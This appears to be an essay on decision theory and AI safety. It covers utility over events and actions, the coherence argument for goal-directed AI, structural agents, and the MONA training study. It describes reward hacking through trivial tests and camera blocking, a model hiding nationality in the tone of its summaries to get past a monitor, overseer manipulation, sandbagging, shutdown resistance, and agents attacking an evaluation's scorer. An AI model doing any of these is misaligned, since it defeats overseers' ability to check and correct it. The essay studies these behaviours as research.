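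In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the AI researcher Abram Demski (2020) uses Jeffrey and Bolker's theory to argue that preferences needn't start from complete situations. He opposes a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, the agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, its utility function gives each configuration a number, and a computer could calculate that number. An agent that cares about beauty would then need a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of particles.

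Demski would assign utilities directly to events, such as "the painting survives". In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, a complete world would be an event that describes everything, but no such event has to exist. The utilities of events only have to satisfy the averaging formula.

He illustrates the difference with an agent that can push a button on any day. Pushing it at some point is worth 10, and never pushing it is worth −10. A program that calculates utility from a complete history would have to search that history for a push. If the agent never pushes the button, the search never ends, so no program can calculate this utility function for every history.

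An agent that evaluates events needs only a probability that it will ever push the button. Suppose it starts with a probability of ½ that it never pushes the button, ¼ that it pushes it on the first day, ⅛ on the second, and so on, which gives an expected utility of 0. After one day without a push, the probability of never pushing rises to ⅔ and the expected utility falls to about −3.3. After two days, the probability is ⅘ and the expected utility is −6. Pushing the button now is always worth 10, so the agent pushes it at once.

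A reviewer commenting below *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* doubts that this works in general. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the agent pushes the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. A computer can work out whether the agent pushes the button on any given day, but no computer can calculate the probability that the agent ever pushes it. Evaluating events can therefore be impossible, just as evaluating worlds can. The reviewer also questions whether anyone needs utility functions that a computer can't calculate, and says that Demski hasn't explained what language the events are in or how the agent revises its utilities.

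Demski later conceded that he had combined three separate points: that beliefs can be about events without worlds, that utilities can also be about events without worlds, and that utilities no computer can calculate are less strange on this approach. The reviewer's example mainly challenges the third. The second matters most for comparing actions with situations, and it seems right, since an agent can rank "I push the button today" above "I wait" without being able to rank complete histories of the universe. This does not count against the small lamp models, because their situations are complete only as far as the model describes them.

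### Actions as programs

Savage's and Jeffrey's theories both start with descriptions of how the world might be. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) object that real choices don't come with a list of states and outcomes. People choose between things like "buy 100 shares of IBM" and "leave the money in the bank".

Their theory starts with a finite set of such *primitive choices* and a finite set of *tests*, which are yes-or-no questions about the world. An agent can combine these into programs of the form "if t then a else b", where a and b may themselves be programs. For example, an investor might buy IBM if her broker recommends it and Google otherwise. The primitive choices are just names, like "press", whereas each action in language-based decisions makes a given sentence true.

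With one test, "the lamp is off", and two primitive choices, pressing and waiting, the programs amount to the four conditional actions in the lamp example. With three tests and ten primitive choices, there are eight combinations of test results and 100 million ways to assign a choice to each combination.

The main axiom is cancellation, which the tea and coffee example illustrated with pairs of actions. It applies to two lists of programs of the same length that, however the tests turn out, call for the same primitive choices the same number of times. If every program in the first list except the last is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then the last program in the second list must be at least as good as its counterpart in the first. Since the lists call for the same choices overall, the last pair must offset any advantage the first list has in the earlier pairs.

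Cancellation requires more than transitivity. Suppose someone has these three preferences:

- tea if it's raining and coffee if it's dry, over coffee if it's raining and tea if it's dry;
- coffee if it's raining and water if it's dry, over water if it's raining and coffee if it's dry;
- water if it's raining and tea if it's dry, over tea if it's raining and water if it's dry.

Together, the three preferred programs call for one tea, one coffee and one water in the rain, and the same when it's dry. So do the three rejected programs. Cancellation therefore rules out this combination of preferences, although Blume and colleagues show that it can be part of a transitive ranking that also satisfies event independence, meaning that a comparison between two programs never depends on what they do in cases where they agree. Expected utility rules out the combination too, because the utilities of the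 three preferred programs must add up to the same total as those of the three rejected ones.

Because the objects of choice are descriptions, an agent can treat two descriptions of the same thing differently. In a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of those who read how many patients out of 100 would survive, 18 per cent preferred radiation, compared with 44 per cent of those who read how many would die, though the figures were equivalent. In the programming language, "90 live" and "10 die" are different tests. If the agent's theory of the world includes their equivalence, cancellation makes the agent indifferent between programs that differ only in which test they use. If it doesn't, the agent can respond differently to the two tests and still maximize expected utility.

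### What the theorem constructs

Blume and colleagues prove that if an agent can compare every program, its preferences between programs satisfy cancellation exactly when some set of states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities represents them as maximizing expected utility. If the agent can't compare some programs, they use a stronger version of cancellation and allow several probability or utility functions.

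1. Treat each combination of test results as a state.
2. Find a number for each primitive choice in each state, such that adding up a program's numbers over all states gives the agent's ranking of programs. Cancellation guarantees that such numbers exist.
3. Give the states any probabilities, as long as none is zero.
4. Let the outcome of making choice a in state s be the pair (s, a), and let its utility be the number from step 2 divided by the probability of s.

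Multiplying each utility by the probability of its state then gives back the numbers from step 2.

Suppose the agent that always presses ranks "always press" first, "always wait" last and the two mixed programs equally in between. We can represent this ranking by letting pressing in either state add 1 to a program's value and waiting add 0, where each amount is the state's probability times the act's utility in that state. If the lamp is equally likely to be off or on, pressing has a utility of 2 in both states. If the lamp is off with a probability of 90 per cent, pressing has a utility of about 1.11 when it is off and 10 when it is on. Both versions fit the agent's preferences, so we cannot infer from them whether it expects to find the lamp off.

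The outcomes in this construction, such as "the lamp was off and the agent pressed", are also enlarged results of the kind that can reproduce any preference between actions in a given situation. Blume and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't provide expected utility without further assumptions, and that talk of beliefs and desires is sensible here only if something outside the theory justifies the chosen outcomes.

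Another of their examples has two primitive choices, a and b, that the agent can't compare, and no tests. Think of someone choosing whether to save the pyramids or the giant panda. Suppose we want to represent her with a single utility function. If there is only one state, each choice has one utility, so she must prefer one of them or be indifferent. If there is only one outcome, both choices lead to it and she must be indifferent. So we need at least two of each, and two are enough:

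| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| choice a | outcome 1 | outcome 2 |
| choice b | outcome 2 | outcome 1 |

Suppose outcome 1 has the higher utility, and the agent has two probability functions, one giving probability 1 to state 1 and the other giving probability 1 to state 2. She counts one choice as at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under both functions. Since a has the higher expected utility under the first function and b under the second, she can't compare them.

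Her language has no tests to describe facts, so the two states can't be facts that she is wondering about. In the general construction, states also record the different ways of completing the agent's preferences without violating cancellation. She would rank a first in state 1 and b first in state 2. This resembles Jeffrey's view that it should be possible to complete a rational person's incomplete preferences coherently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most decision theorists share this view.

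### Whether constructed outcomes explain anything

If we construct outcomes from an agent's preferences, it is hard to see how those outcomes could explain the preferences. "Off and pressed" has a high utility because the agent prefers to press, so explaining that preference by the utility would be circular. Blume and colleagues agree that representation theorems "merely provide a description" of preferences, and say that decision theorists don't claim otherwise.

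Easwaran finds the same problem in the standard interpretations of Savage and Jeffrey. If having certain probabilities and utilities consists only of having preferences that fit them, an agent necessarily prefers whatever has the highest expected utility according to its own probabilities and utilities, so "maximize expected utility" is no longer advice. He would instead start with probabilities and utilities and use them to determine what agents ought to prefer, as Peterson does in his derivation.

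With three tests and ten primitive choices, 80 constructed numbers determine the ranking of all 100 million programs. This may count as an explanation in Vredenburgh's sense, in which a preference explains a choice by showing how the choice fits with many others. But the numbers in step 2 already do this, before the construction introduces outcomes or probabilities.

Outcomes add more to the model when the modeller fixes them in advance, as with sums of money, because the claim that an agent cares about them can then turn out to be false. Blume and colleagues prove a theorem for this case too, but it needs several more axioms and a language in which agents can also randomize between choices. One of the axioms requires the agent to rank the outcomes the same way whatever the tests show. An agent that always presses would violate this axiom if the fixed outcomes were just light and darkness.

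Even then, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that someone could satisfy Savage's axioms while having beliefs and desires quite different from the probabilities and utilities used to represent her preferences. But it suggests that the best explanation of her preferences will usually be that she really has those probabilities and utilities. That is plausible when we have other evidence of what she believes, such as what she says or how she responds to news.

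Blume and colleagues give an example in which that other evidence distinguishes two investors with the same preferences. Both prefer $50,000 to 100 Google shares, and the shares to nothing. To represent either investor with $50,000 and nothing as the only outcomes, we need a state in which the shares are as good as $50,000 and another in which they are worthless. The first investor has no concept of a good investment, so she can't be wondering which state holds. The second has the concept, and would value the shares at $50,000 if she knew they were a good investment and at nothing if she knew they weren't. Only the second could give these states as her reason for ranking the shares between $50,000 and nothing.

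## Preferences over actions in the debate on coherent artificial agents

Whether constructed outcomes explain anything matters more when the agent is a powerful computer program. A well-known argument in AI safety holds that any sufficiently capable program will pursue outcomes, because otherwise others could exploit it. In full, it runs:

1. A highly capable agent won't let anyone exploit it.
2. An agent that nobody can exploit maximizes the expected value of some utility function.
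3. An agent that maximizes expected utility steers the world towards outcomes it ranks highly.
4. Resources and continued operation help to bring about almost any outcome.
5. So a highly capable agent will try to gain resources and keep itself running.

The usual example for the first two premises is an agent with circular preferences. It would pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. A trader who offers these swaps in turn can collect three cents and leave the agent with an apple, as it began. An agent that satisfies the four standard axioms of expected utility theory can't lose money this way.

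The second premise is slightly too strong, because an agent could keep its circular preferences and add a rule about its own past. If it refuses any trade that would return it to something it held before but with less money, it stops at the banana, having lost two cents. This is still a bad result, since it prefers the apple it started with, but the trader can't keep taking its money. Bales notes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, which focuses on the argument from expected utility, that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky holds a more nuanced view than this simple version.

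The third premise has the bigger gap. It follows from the second only if the agent's utility is assigned to outcomes, meaning how the world turns out, and the axioms don't require that. When the agent can predict everything with certainty, the axioms require little more than a complete and transitive ranking of something, and transitivity alone seems unlikely to make an agent seize resources.

### A robot that only twitches

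The AI researcher Rohin Shah made this objection with the example of a robot that does nothing but twitch. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, sums up Shah's reasoning in two premises: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So we can't infer that a system is goal-directed just because it maximizes some utility function.

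To prove the first premise, Shah takes any policy and defines a utility for each action a after each history h:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would choose a after h, and 0 otherwise.

Over ten steps, a robot that twitches every time gets a total utility of 10, and one that misses a single twitch gets 9. The construction needs a small change if the robot's actions can end the run. If the third twitch breaks the robot, for example, twitching every time gets only 3, while skipping that twitch loses 1 but leaves many more steps in which to gain utility. We can fix this by setting the utility of every later step to 0 once the robot departs from its policy.

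This is the triviality objection again, now applied to the third premise. Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems, but he argues that the reasons for expecting this must come from facts about how people build AI, not from the theorems. He doesn't conclude that advanced AI is safe.

An agent whose utility function mentions only its own actions is not necessarily harmless. Suppose the lamp's button wears out after ten presses unless the agent spends a step oiling it. An agent that simply prefers pressing now to doing anything else gets ten clicks. An agent that ranks histories by how many clicks they contain will stop to oil the button, and can get 91 clicks in a hundred steps. Unlike the first agent, it has a reason to protect its ability to press later, and so to guard the oil and stop anyone who wants to unplug the lamp.

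### Future states and everything else

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, distinguishes preferences over future states from preferences over anything else. Greedy John's preference for being richer is of the first kind, and a rule against turning left now is of the second. We can still write the rule as a ranking of histories by giving −1 to every history in which the agent turns left now and +1 to the rest. Rankings of histories also have other uses. Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between histories of equal length, so that they won't give anything up to delay a shutdown.

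The fourth premise of the coherence argument also depends on this distinction. Suppose a robot faces two doors. The left door leads to a single room, where the robot can stand, sit or jump. The right door leads to a corridor, from which the robot can enter any of three rooms. If we assign values to the four rooms at random, the best room is behind the right door three times out of four. Most robots that rank rooms will therefore go right, which keeps more rooms open to them.

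Now suppose we assign random values to whole histories instead. There are three histories behind each door, so the robot is as likely to go left as right. Alex Turner has proved theorems about the first case, where rewards attach to states at random. If the agent looks far enough ahead, the best policies tend to lead to places from which more final states are reachable. These theorems don't show that an agent will care about states.

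### Whether such agents would be useful

Shah accepts the objection that nobody would build a robot that only twitches, but points out that this is a fact about the builders. Grace (2021) disagrees with him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts. She compares the twitching robot to an airline passenger. The airline could boast of having pumped money out of the passenger, but the passenger isn't worried, and the robot might likewise care about whole histories rather than separate gains. Grace grants that on this view any behaviour might be what some creature wants. In her title, she claims only that coherence is a force towards goals, which is weaker than a proof. Fernandez similarly accepts Shah's argument as sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

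One possible connection is simplicity. A full table of what to do in every situation soon grows too large to store, so a capable agent has to work from something shorter. A goal is often a short description of a lot of behaviour. But a rule like "always twitch" is shorter than most goals, so simplicity is a reason to expect goals only in agents that do something difficult.

Defenders of the coherence argument often have training in mind. If developers grade a program by outcomes, strategies that trade in circles or waste energy will score badly, and training will remove them. That is probably the best reason to expect agents that care about outcomes, and recent events give it some support. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed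 at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

But this argument's conclusion depends on the grading, not on coherence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that an agent with any history of behaviour could be coherent, because its utility function could rate that history above every other. Bales suggests that finding out what goals, if any, an advanced AI is likely to develop matters more, at least sometimes, than modelling its decision procedure. If the goals come from the grading, developers might get different goals by grading something else.

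### Copying a profitable trader

Some agents with preferences between actions would be very useful. Suppose A is a trading program that cares only about profit. We can define a second agent's utility for each action a in each situation s:

U(s, a) = 1 if A would choose a in s, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that maximizes this utility at every step does whatever A does and earns the same profit, though profit isn't a term in its utility function. This is Shah's construction with a useful program in place of the robot.

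Ranking actions lets a designer change the rule. Suppose the agent gets 1 for copying A when A would act legally, 1 for making no trade when A would break the law, and 0 for anything else. Here is how the three programs do on two days, with invented profits.

| Situation | What A does | A's profit | Copy's profit | Law-abiding version's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a share is underpriced | buys it legally | 10 | 10 | 10 |
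| someone leaks news of a merger | trades on the leak illegally | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Supporters of this approach hold that agents with preferences over actions can be as competitive as we like. An exact copy of A is as competitive as A by definition, but it breaks the law whenever A does. The version that obeys the law earns 10 where A earns 60. It may also miss legal profits. If a legal trade worth 8 were available on the second day, the agent would still make no trade. A designer could fix this by working out what A would choose from a shorter list containing only the legal trades.

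Plans with several steps cause more problems. Suppose A legally buys shares on Monday because it plans to spread a false rumour on Tuesday and sell on Wednesday. The law-abiding version copies the purchase, does nothing on Tuesday, and is left with shares that were worth buying only as part of the fraud. A rule that checks each action separately can therefore produce worse results than either following the whole plan or never starting it. It can also permit the legal first steps of an illegal plan.

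The utility function is also defined in terms of A, so someone has to build A first. A developer could train A on profit and then train a second program to imitate it within the law. Two training runs might roughly double the cost, which would be expensive for a large model but possibly feasible. This doesn't help if A is dangerous enough to do serious harm before anyone copies it. Profit is also easier to grade than legality, because a firm knows its profit every day but may wait years for a court's verdict.

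The law-abiding version can still earn more than A if someone enforces the law. Suppose A was trained on daily profit and so ignores later fines. If the illegal trade has a 30 per cent chance of leading to a fine of 200, its expected cost is 60. A then makes nothing on average over the two days, while the law-abiding version makes 10. So whether an agent with such preferences is as competitive as the original varies from case to case. Much depends on how closely others watch the agents, and on whether firms in a race think they can afford the second training run.

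### Choosing an action and choosing a rule

The trader's copy can work internally in more than one way. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* assumes that each agent actually maximizes an explicit utility function, and classifies agents by what that function is about. The essay draws a boundary between the agent and its environment, and calls an agent *consequential* if it assigns utility to any of four kinds of thing.

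| What the agent values | Example |
|---|---|
| states of the environment | a program that wants as many paperclips as possible |
| its own internal states | a program that cares only about being happy |
| its observations | a program that wants to build itself a perfect virtual reality |
| its actions | a robot that wants to twitch |

"Consequential" is a slightly confusing name for the last row, since the twitching robot doesn't care what its twitching leads to. The essay also puts people who follow moral duties in this row, and notes that someone can value more than one kind of thing, as does a utilitarian who refuses to break certain rules.

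A *structural* agent assigns utility to the functions that connect these things, such as the function from its internal states to its actions. It chooses the decision rule that would be best to have, rather than the action that would be best now, and then does what that rule prescribes. With the lamp, it would choose between rules such as "always press" and "press only if the lamp is off".

Suppose a designer wants a program to do what a human overseer approves of. A consequential program takes whichever action will get the most approval, so it has a reason to tamper with the overseer. It might, for example, persuade her that it is conscious and deserves a reward. A structural program instead adopts the decision rule that she would approve of most. She is unlikely to approve of a rule that tells the program to manipulate her, so the program has no direct reason to tamper. It could still adopt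 an unsafe rule that looks safe to her.

Yet for every structural agent that values its own decision rule, there is a consequential agent that behaves identically. If d is the rule the structural agent likes best, we give the consequential agent a utility of 1 for doing d(i) in internal state i and 0 for doing anything else. It looks only one step ahead, and at each step it does what d prescribes. Like the two lamp devices, the two agents choose in different ways but act the same, so watching them wouldn't show which was which.

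Structural agents may also have indirect preferences about what happens to them. Suppose a question-answering program's goal is to match an ideal rule on the questions people are likely to ask. It matches the rule on 99 per cent of easy questions and 60 per cent of hard ones, so it scores 79.5 per cent if people ask equal numbers of each. If it acts as though it can answer only easy questions, people may stop asking the hard ones, which would raise its score to 99 per cent. The program would then be choosing a rule partly for its effects, which the structural design was supposed to avoid. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes this incentive to hide abilities as an open problem.

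### Rating actions during training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way of training programs on ratings of their actions. Because ordinary reinforcement learning counts later rewards as well as the current one, it can teach a program a plan whose early steps make later rewards easier to get in a way the designer didn't want. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. In their method, the program learns to maximize only

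reward for this step + overseer's approval of this action.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The overseer's approval of an action reflects how useful they expect it to be later, but it must not depend on what actually happens later.

The Google DeepMind team compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The second reward depended mostly on how many of these tests the code passed. The team used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

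Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, so it got high rewards for poor code. The model trained with MONA got lower rewards but did better on separate, high-quality tests, though both methods used the same ratings. The task is somewhat artificial because the team had told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. Without that instruction, it was already too good for training to improve it.

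In the second task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality. The team built the data so that the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality matched it every time. With ordinary training, the model did better than it could have without using nationality, while its average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1.

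The ordinary model had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. For one applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary was favourable when she was Welsh and doubtful when the team changed her nationality to English. Changing the nationalities sharply lowered the ordinary model's score but made almost no difference to the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality. The team ran each method with five seeds. In one run they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary model still hid it. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

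The third task was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent got 1 for pushing a box into the hole and lost 0.01 at every step. The task ended when the camera detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. If the intended route takes 10 steps and the blocking route takes 30, they earn 0.9 and 1.7. Agents that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera, while a MONA agent with accurate approval pushed in one box as intended. When the team added noise to the approval, agents needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but some settings still gave good performance without blocking.

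Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on outcomes. In the loan task, they had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, then rated the summary by the result. The model soon learned to hide nationality in the tone again, because this influenced the frozen copy. Making a model look only one step ahead doesn't help much if the rating for that step already includes the later result.

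MONA also can't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. It can reduce performance too, since an overseer may not approve of a brilliant action she doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder. But they prove that if approval matches the value of continuing with an expert's policy, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. A further experiment with auctions was inconclusive because the ordinary agents never settled into the collusion that MONA was meant to prevent.

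The language-model tasks had only two steps, and Gemini 1.5 Flash is far weaker than current models, so the results don't show how well the method works for agents on long tasks. In January 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, because developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking.

### What the trained agent prefers

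In MONA, the overseer compares actions in a given situation, but usually by predicting their results. Her ratings of summaries or tests therefore come at least partly from a ranking of outcomes. The method replaces actual results in the training signal with her predictions, which is different from teaching a program to value actions for their own sake.

The ratings also don't show what the program has come to prefer. A program might write an honest summary because it ranks that action first, or because it expects a high rating. It would behave the same way in either case as long as honest summaries get the best ratings. But if it found a dishonest summary that the overseer would rate higher, it would write that summary only if it were choosing by expected rating. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under their model of the training, a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or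 rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the rating of its current action.

The test with changed nationalities is good evidence about what the model's decisions depended on, but it doesn't show whether the model cared about fairness, approval or nothing at all. The researchers know how the grid agent chooses because they wrote the procedure that computes a value for each action, whereas nobody wrote such a procedure for Gemini. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers give a model a "character", it may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning didn't encourage. A model could then have preferences about the future even though every reward in that training was for a single step.
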